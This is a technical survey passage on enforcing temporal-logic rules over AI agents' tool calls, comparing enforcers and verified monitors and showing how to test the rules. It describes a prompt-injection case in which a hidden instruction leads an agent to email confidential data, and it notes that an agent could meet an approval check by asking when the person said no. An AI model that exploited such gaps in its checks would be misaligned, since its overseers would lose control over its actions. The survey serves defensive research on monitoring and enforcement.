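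### EnfPoly and the limits of reacting

EnfPoly, a 2022 extension of MonPoly, responds to each time-point with a list of events to suppress and a list of events to cause. Its developers, Hublet, Basin and Krstić, consider rules whose truth at each moment depends only on the present and the past. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* proves that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary rule of this kind is enforceable.

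EnfPoly therefore accepts only formulas with a guard. In every alternative that leads to a violation, there must be an event that the enforcer can suppress, or a missing event that it can cause. In the violation formula

delete(o) and not once approve(o),

the guard is delete(o), and suppressing it makes the whole formula false. Every enforceable rule of this kind has an equivalent version with guards, but the author may have to find it by hand.

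One correction can cause another violation. In an example with automatic doors, a violation occurs if door 1 opens, or if door 1 does not open and door 2 does not close. Stopping door 1 from opening removes the first violation but creates the second, so EnfPoly also closes door 2. It repeats such corrections until none are necessary. This could go on forever if EnfPoly kept causing and suppressing the same event, so it does not do both to events with the same name. The separate names delete and purge also meet this condition.

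EnfPoly guarantees that the corrected trace always obeys the rule and that a trace that already obeys it stays unchanged. Hublet and colleagues measured an average time of less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on random formulas and traces.

An ordinary monitor can also serve as an enforcer if it never has to cause events. The program saves the monitor's state before each time-point. If the monitor finds a violation, the program restores that state and gives the monitor the time-point again without the suppressable events. In the tests with random formulas, MonPoly used this way was 4 to 20 times slower than EnfPoly. The method also blocks too much when several actions share a time-point, because one unapproved deletion blocks the approved ones as well. Maris, a 2025 system for AI agents, calls MonPoly from the agent runtime.

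### Acting before a deadline

EnfPoly acts only when an event arrives. If the agent created f2 and then stopped, nothing would prompt EnfPoly to purge the file. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, which can also act just before each tick of the clock.

When the agent creates f2 at time 1, WhyEnf stores the obligation that someone must delete or purge f2 within 5 time units. At each tick, it reduces the remaining time. At time 6 no time remains, so WhyEnf causes purge(f2). If the agent had deleted f2 earlier, WhyEnf would have dropped the obligation.

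WhyEnf determines whether it can enforce a formula from the formula's structure:

- To make "φ and ψ" false, it needs control over only one of the two parts. To make it true, it needs control over both.
- It can make "eventually[0,5] φ" true by causing φ at the end of the interval. Without an upper limit, it could postpone φ forever, so it rejects the formula.
- It cannot make "previous φ" true or false, because it cannot change the past.
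- When it has to act on every object with some property, the object's name must come from an event that has already happened or from the formula. Otherwise, it might have to cause infinitely many events.

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on seven data-protection policies and a log of 5,630 events from a real system. Six of the policies were enforceable, although one, which requires the system to eventually delete all data it collects, first needed a specific deadline. The seventh, which requires the system to eventually use all data it collects, was not enforceable because the enforcer could stop the system from using data but could not make it do so.

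The log covers 515 days, so it was replayed much faster than real time. On the most demanding policy, WhyEnf took 20 milliseconds on average and at most 96, at an average of 51 events per second. EnfPoly, which could enforce only two of the seven policies, took 0.1 milliseconds on average and at most 1 millisecond on the same policy.

### Counting before a file exists

EnfGuard, the successor to WhyEnf and EnfPoly, adds counts, sums, functions and named definitions (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, 2025). It supports all 39 policies in the paper's benchmarks, compared with 17 for WhyEnf and 7 for EnfPoly.

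The limit rule needs a new form here. The original formula compares the number of live files with 2 but does not identify an action that the enforcer could refuse. This version does:

always for every x: create(x) → not exists c: ((c ← CNT(o) live(o)) and c > 2).

The count includes the proposed file. At @6 it reaches 3, so the enforcer suppresses create(f4).

Functions can make an enforcer run forever. Suppose every file needs a backup whose name ends in ".bak", and the author writes

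always for every o: create(o) → create(o + ".bak").

If the enforcer can cause create events, it reacts to create(f1) by creating f1.bak, then f1.bak.bak, and so on. EnfGuard rejects this formula. Giving the backup a separate event name, such as backup(o + ".bak"), stops the chain after one step.

EnfGuard kept up with 1,000 to 14,000 events per second on simple policies, and with 20 to 200 when it often had to count or cause events. Its longest delay was below 20 milliseconds in most cases, but it was too slow to enforce one policy for the Internet Computer in real time. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) covers instrumentation, the code that connects a system to its enforcer.

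None of these tools has recursive definitions, so they cannot work out who descends from whom. The harness can do it for them. When p3 starts p4, the harness writes one event ancestor(x, p4) for each ancestor x. The rule then needs no recursion:

always for every x, y: act(y) → not (once revoke(x) and once ancestor(x, y)).

### Checking each tool call with a solver

The tools above were not made for language models. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, checks each tool call while the model is writing it. Its rule language relates calls by their arguments. The approval rule becomes

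Before(delete(file = f1), True, approve(file = f2), f1 == f2).

Every deletion needs an earlier approve call for the same file, and "True" means this applies to all values of f1. Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls, so asking for approval must be a tool call too. The condition should also check the tool's output, because otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule by asking, even if the person answered "no".

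Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one first-order formula. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, then checks whether the call is allowed. If it isn't, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and steer the model towards different words. Commercial providers don't allow that much control, so Agent-C has to send them the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context.

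The following results come from τ-bench, with tasks in online retail and airline booking:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking the policy. It remains well below 100% because an agent can obey every rule and still fail the task. Weaker models gained more. For example, Qwen3-32B's utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, but with DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model as the judge, it fell to 9.6% instead.

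The 100% figure covers tool calls on these benchmarks, checked against policies that someone has translated into Agent-C's language. It doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer in ordinary text, or mistakes in the translation. For example, the policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formal condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". On its own, that condition doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

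Agent-C also cannot make an agent take an action that a rule requires. For example, a rule can require the agent to close each file after opening it. If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and the file stays open.

### Rules over a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses Datalog, a database query language with recursive rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads a confidential file and then tries to email an outside address.

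FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with arrows from each event to later events it may have influenced. It marks an event as tainted if the event comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event. It similarly marks events that depend on confidential data. The policy denies any external message that has both marks, so FORGE blocks the email without having to recognise the hidden instruction.

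The descent rule takes three lines, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Desc(x, y) :- Spawn(x, y).
Desc(x, y) :- Spawn(x, z), Desc(z, y).
Deny(a)    :- Act(a, y), Revoked(x), Desc(x, y).
```

FORGE evaluates these rules on all the facts it has, so it finds every chain even if the spawn events arrived out of order. The short recursive definition in MFOTL misses some of these chains. Evaluation always ends because the set of facts is finite.

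Datalog has no temporal operators or time limits. A rule can require an earlier approval, but FORGE checks rules only when an agent proposes an action, so it cannot delete a file whose deletion is overdue.

Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE was about as secure on AgentDojo as information-flow control, which restricts where data from untrusted or confidential sources may go. Agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the policy and facts are correct and every relevant action passes through the check.

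### Temporal contracts and guidance

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which separates what the agent must do from what it may rely on. A contract might assume that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data and require the agent to stay within the authorised refund limit. If something goes wrong, the verdict shows whether the service or the agent was at fault.

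ContrAgent translates each contract into a finite automaton. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with language-model judges and other guardrails, and its delay per call was orders of magnitude shorter.

ContrAgent is limited to a fixed list of predicates, however, so it has the same difficulty as propositional logic. It can remember a value, such as the most recently approved file, and compare later calls with it. But on the run approve(f1), approve(f2), delete(f1), it would refuse the legitimate deletion of f1 because it would remember only f2. It can also count calls, but a limit on create calls restricts how many files the agent ever creates, not how many are live.

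*MENTOR* avoids this difficulty by tracking each combination of arguments separately, much as trace slicing does. In a travel-booking example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The same approach would work for the approval rule, with one copy of the rule for each file.

Before the run, MENTOR's builder program models the rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. It marks calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. MENTOR can therefore block these calls before any rule is broken. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding.

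An agent whose call is simply refused can get stuck repeating it. MENTOR therefore suggests a call that would help, such as the missing distance check, or a permitted argument. However, it relies on a language model to translate tasks and some tool outputs into formal events, so a translation error can lead to a wrong decision.

The systems differ most in how they handle objects created during the run:

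| System | Rules for each created object | Limit on live objects | Deadlines | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly | yes | no counting | only checks past times when an event arrives | only with ancestor events |
| WhyEnf | yes | no counting | yes, by causing the action | only with ancestor events |
| EnfGuard | yes | yes | yes, by causing the action | only with ancestor events |
| Agent-C | yes, by comparing arguments | if a tool reports the number | can require a later call, but without a time limit | if a tool reports them |
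| FORGE | yes | if an outside function supplies the number | no | yes |
| ContrAgent | only for remembered values | counts calls instead | can require a later call, but without a time limit | no |
| MENTOR | yes, with separate tracking | if something else computes the number | can require a call before the agent finishes | no |

EnfGuard has the broadest coverage and is the best fit for the approval, limit and deadline rules together. FORGE is the natural choice for the descent rule.

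### Refused work and delays

False alarms do more harm in an enforcer than in a monitor, because they stop legitimate work instead of taking up a few minutes of someone's time. The payee rule from the previous section raised alarms in 24% of harmless banking runs, and enforcing it would have blocked payments in that 24%.

FORGE's example policy could also refuse harmless messages. By default, everything an agent has read counts as a possible influence on what it does next. Once the agent has read an untrusted document and a confidential file, every later email to an outsider has both marks, even if it only confirms a lunch appointment. More precise tracking, or a separate agent for each task, would reduce such refusals.

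Causing an action also has risks. A purge at the deadline may delete a file that the agent is still using, so the harness should warn the agent some time in advance.

The check usually takes less than a tenth of a second, which is short compared with the seconds a language model needs to choose its next action. Repeated attempts add more delay, especially if each one sends the whole prompt again.

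For deadlines, WhyEnf's guarantee holds only if the time between clock ticks is longer than the sum of the system's processing time, the enforcer's delay and the time to send two messages between them. If these take 50, 96 and twice 10 milliseconds, the total is 166 milliseconds, so one tick per second is safe but ten per second are too many.

The operator also has to decide what happens if the enforcer crashes. Stopping the agent is safer than letting it continue without checks, but overdue files stay where they are while it is stopped.

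### Several agents creating objects at once

Suppose a rule allows at most two live files, one file is live, and two agents each ask to create another. If the enforcer checks both requests before either new file appears in the log, it counts only one live file each time and allows both requests, leaving three files live.

To prevent this, the enforcer should handle requests one at a time and count a file as live as soon as it allows the creation. If the creation then fails, the harness reports the failure with an event that removes the file from the count. Some systems assign an identifier, such as document number 4817 in the previous section, only after creation. In that case, the enforcer can use the number of the tool call until the real identifier arrives.

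Putting both requests at the same time-point causes the opposite problem. The count is then three for both, so EnfGuard's algorithm refuses both, although allowing one would not have broken the rule. With separate time-points, it allows the first and refuses the second.

The system's state can also change between the check and the action. For example, the enforcer may allow one agent to delete the approved file f2, but before the deletion runs, another agent renames f2 and gives its old name to f1. The deletion then destroys f1 instead. The harness can prevent this by locking the name until the deletion is complete, or by using a fixed identifier to delete the file.

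If the agents run on several computers, enforcing a limit on live files requires one shared count. WhyEnf's guarantee also assumes that the enforcer receives events in the order they happen. FORGE's graph does not order unrelated events, which is fine for tracing influence but not for deciding which of two agents may create the last file the limit allows.

### Actions that bypass the tool layer

A check on tool calls can't stop individual deletions inside a script such as tidy.py. The harness can instead remove the command line or confine it to a sandbox that contains only disposable files.

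The check can also run inside the operating system's kernel. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) does this with eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel. Its rules can refer to earlier events, and no later event can undo a violation, so the kernel has to block an action that would violate a rule before it takes effect.

The kernel handles file deletions but has no record of a person's approval in a chat window. To enforce the approval rule, the harness must pass each approval to the kernel, along with a file identifier that both use. eBPF tables usually have a fixed maximum size. When a table is full, the program can safely drop old approvals but not old revocations.

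## Testing the rule and the monitor

An enforcer acts on a wrong verdict immediately, so it is worth looking for errors before the run. Suppose a monitor reports the deletion of f2 although a manager approved it. If approve(f2) is missing from the log, the fault is in how the harness records events. If the approval is there, someone can evaluate the formula by hand, using the definitions of its operators. If the formula is false, its author formalized the rule incorrectly, and if it is true, the monitor evaluated it incorrectly.

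A missed violation does not prompt this kind of check the way a false alarm does, so both the formula and the monitor need tests with known answers.

### Short traces with known answers

Suppose an approval is valid for 5 time units and ends early if someone creates the file again. The author writes

always for every o: delete(o) → ((not exists p: create(p)) since[0,5) approve(o)).

On the running log, this formula correctly reports f2 at @7 and nothing else, but it still contains two mistakes. To find them, the person writing the rule starts with a short trace that obeys it and changes one thing at a time, writing down the expected violations before running the monitor.

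| Test | Trace | Expected violation | Reported violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule obeyed | @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f1), @2 delete(f1) | none | none |
| No approval | @0 create(f1), @2 delete(f1) | f1 at @2 | f1 at @2 |
| Approval for another file | @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f2), @2 delete(f1) | f1 at @2 | f1 at @2 |
| Two files interleaved | @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f1), @2 create(f2), @3 delete(f1) | none | f1 at @3 (wrong) |
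| Name reused | @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f1), @2 delete(f1), @3 create(f1), @4 delete(f1) | f1 at @4 | f1 at @4 |
| Last permitted moment | @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f1), @6 delete(f1) | none | f1 at @6 (wrong) |
| One time unit later | @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f1), @7 delete(f1) | f1 at @7 | f1 at @7 |

In the interleaved trace, creating f2 cancels the approval of f1, because `exists p: create(p)` is true whichever file the agent creates. The other false alarm comes from the interval [0,5), which leaves out 5. The corrected formula passes all seven tests:

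always for every o: delete(o) → ((not create(o)) since[0,5] approve(o)).

The remaining traces catch formulas that accept an approval of any file, such as `once exists p: approve(p)`, or of an earlier file with the same name, such as `once[0,5] approve(o)`.

In two more tests, the approval and the deletion occur at separate time-points with the same time-stamp, once in each order. Tests of the deadline rule also need an event after the deadline. Ideally, someone who knows the rule but hasn't seen the formula writes some of the traces, because the formula's author may overlook the same case in the tests as in the formula.

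### How people misread temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers in three of its surveys.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

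All the researchers had seen LTL before, and most worked in formal methods. Each had only two formulas to write, so their 28% is based on 58 answers. People seem to find it easier to judge whether a given trace satisfies a formula. When the 57 students did this, 64 of their 513 answers, about 12%, showed an identifiable misconception. This is a good reason to discuss a rule through example traces.

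The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". At the front of a formula this does no harm in MonPoly, which checks the formula at every time-point anyway. Inside a formula it matters. The rule "after its account is revoked, the agent must never act" becomes

always (revoke → always not act).

Without the second "always", the formula forbids an action only at the moment of revocation. The past version, act → not once revoke, avoids this mistake because it doesn't need a second "always".

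People also misread "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "(not cookie) until homework_done", which requires the child to finish the homework at some point. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 interviewed students misread such formulas as allowing the second part never to happen. Others thought the first part must become false when the second becomes true, so the child would have to eat a cookie the moment the homework is done.

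The same misreading would affect an approval rule. The formula (not delete(o)) until approve(o) requires someone to approve the file eventually, even if the agent never deletes it. The register version of the rule therefore has a separate case for files that the agent keeps.

Experts can make mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues call the formula "(always red) until (not red)" unsatisfiable, but a trace in which the red light is off from the start satisfies it. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), a later study that also examined finite traces, again found mistakes among experts. The 2022 surveys had no quantifiers over objects, so they don't measure the error rate for first-order rules.

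### Rules translated by language models

Kamath and colleagues report that frontier language models can translate English rules into Agent-C's language. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that the best systems already had near-perfect scores on older benchmarks for translation into temporal logic. But those benchmarks test only the logical structure, not whether a system connects the words to the right propositions in a new setting.

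A model could get the structure of the approval rule right but use request_approval(o), the agent's question, instead of approve(o), the person's answer. The 2025 benchmark therefore tests the choice of propositions separately and supplies sample traces for checking the formulas.

Translations are hard to score because different formulas can have the same meaning. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which concerns a logic of what groups of agents can achieve, first checks for an exact match with a reference formula and, if there is none, uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is the same. That model may miss the same subtle errors as the translator. For a monitor, the event names are fixed, so the rule's author can run the translation and the reference formula on the same traces and compare the verdicts.

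*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests translation on 15 requirements for which people had already written formulas. It concentrates on smaller and cheaper models, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest ones, and 15 requirements are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Each model also explains its formula in English, which helps a reviewer, but the explanation may describe the intended rule instead of the formula.

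An author can also ask for several translations and look for a trace on which they disagree. For example, `once approve(o)` and `(not create(o)) since approve(o)` disagree on the trace that reuses f1. The author then only has to decide which verdict is right. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning LTL formulas on finite traces through such questions. For first-order formulas, no algorithm can always determine whether two candidates ever disagree, but a search through short traces can find many differences.

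### What the proof of VeriMon covers

VeriMon's algorithm has a proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People write the proof, and a small core program checks every step. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, prove two properties for every formula in the monitorable fragment:

- Every valuation that the monitor outputs satisfies the formula at the stated time-point.
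- If a valuation satisfies the formula at some time-point however the log continues, the monitor eventually outputs it.

When the algorithm monitors a rule, the formula describes violations of that rule, so the algorithm raises no false alarms and eventually reports every violation. The proof shows that the stored tables start correct and stay correct after each new time-point. For example, after @3 in the running log, the table for live(o) must contain only f2.

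Isabelle translates the verified algorithm into about 2,800 lines of the programming language OCaml. Several things remain outside the proof:

- VeriMon uses MonPoly's unverified programs for reading formulas and logs, and about 130 lines of unverified code connect them to the algorithm. If the formula reader put the brackets in the wrong place, VeriMon would correctly evaluate the wrong formula.
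- The guarantee also depends on Isabelle's translation into OCaml, the OCaml compiler and the computer.
- People have to check that the formal definition of MFOTL in Isabelle is the intended one.
- The proof doesn't cover the collection of the log or the author's choice of formula.

The original VeriMon processed roughly 4,000 events per second on a formula with past and future operators, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. Basin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to data structures that VeriMon can't change in place and to layers of abstraction that made the proof manageable. An operator can run MonPoly live and check the saved log again with VeriMon, which would take about four minutes for a million events at the speed above.

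### Comparing monitors on random inputs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. If one of them is VeriMon, a difference probably means that the other monitor is wrong. Schneider and colleagues generated formulas with two to five operators and up to six free variables. For each combination of these numbers, they tested 1,000 formulas, each on four traces of 20 to 100 time-points.

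The generator drew random values from a range of a billion numbers and repeated some recent ones, because otherwise two events would almost never have concerned the same object. Random tests of the approval rule also need to repeat values, or nearly every deletion will be unapproved.

The tests exposed two errors in MonPoly. It reported an extra violation after the end of a log, at a time-point that did not exist. It also gave wrong results for some formulas of the form "α and not (β since α)" in which the variables appear in a different order in the two copies of α. The second error was in a heavily optimised part of the program.

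DejaVu had three discrepancies, all in formulas with equalities or other comparisons. It could not read formulas that consist only of comparisons, and it missed violations of two other kinds of formula. One of them was

not exists x: (x = 24 and not p(x)).

If p(24) does not occur, this formula is false, so DejaVu should report a violation. But when a formula compares a variable with a number, DejaVu considers only values that have already appeared in the trace. If 24 has not appeared, it finds no such x and reports no violation. A rule that names a particular account or file therefore needs a test in which that name never occurs.

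Differential testing of VeriMon against MonPoly would miss an error in the programs that read formulas and logs, because both monitors use the same programs. It also misses errors in the translated log, because they affect every monitor.

### Verdicts with reasons

A monitor can also justify each verdict. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, present WhyMon, which outputs a proof for every verdict. For f2 under the approval rule, the proof has this structure:

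```
delete(f2) → once approve(f2) is false at @7, because
    delete(f2) is in the log at @7, and
    once approve(f2) is false at @7, because
        approve(f2) is not in the log at @0, @1, @2, @3, @4, @6 or @7
```

For every other name, the implication is true at @7 because the log contains no deletion of that file then. One proof covers all these names, so WhyMon needs only two proofs for the infinitely many values of o.

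A separate program, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, can check these proofs against the log. The monitor is unverified, but if it reached a wrong verdict, its proof would fail the check. The output must cover every value of o, so the checker would also detect an output that left out f2.

Explanations help to find mistakes in formulas too. In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel wrote a rule to detect stolen accounts from logins in different countries, such as a login as user 5 from Norway followed less than 2.6 minutes later by one from Romania. Their first formula tried to express that the user had not logged in between the two attempts by negating "every login by this user is from country c". If the user makes no login at all, that statement is automatically true, so its negation is false when it should be true. The explanations revealed this mistake. They also revealed missing brackets,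 because they pointed to the future instead of the past.

The same check is useful when a monitor reports no violations. If the approval rule refers to delete(o) but the harness records deletions as remove(o), the rule always holds, and the explanation is always that delete(o) did not occur.

WhyMon accepts negation anywhere but doesn't support equality between variables, counting or recursive definitions, so it can handle the approval and deadline rules but not the limit and descent rules. It is also slow. On the Nokia log of about 5 million time-points, Lima and colleagues measured 17 minutes and 51 seconds for one rule, compared with 1 minute and 10 seconds for MonPoly, which outputs much less. The graphical interface works poorly with complex rules on traces of more than 500 time-points.

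Lima and colleagues suggest using a faster monitor to search the whole log and WhyMon to explain the relevant parts. The excerpt given to WhyMon must contain everything that can affect the verdict, which for the approval rule means all events about the reported file.

### A checklist for reviewers

| Question about the deployment | Failure that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Do the test traces include two interleaved files? | Creating f2 cancelled the approval of f1. |
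| Do they include a reused name? | `once[0,5] approve(o)` accepted the deletion of a new, unapproved file. |
| Do they test each time limit exactly and one unit beyond it? | The interval [0,5) rejected a permitted deletion. |
| Has a second person judged sample traces without seeing the formula? | Nearly half of the students' formulas, and over a quarter of the researchers', were wrong. |
| If a language model translated the rule, has someone checked every event name? | A request for approval could count as an approval. |
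| Has someone compared the brackets in the formula that the monitor reads with the intended ones? | Missing brackets changed the rule about stolen accounts. |
| Has a verified monitor rechecked a saved log? | MonPoly reported a violation at a time-point that did not exist. |
| If the rule names a particular object, is there a test in which that name never occurs? | DejaVu missed a violation involving the number 24. |
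| When the monitor reports nothing, has someone checked why the rule holds? | The rule holds automatically if the log says remove(o) instead of delete(o). |
| Can the chosen monitor keep up with the agent? | WhyMon took about 15 times as long as MonPoly on the Nokia log. |
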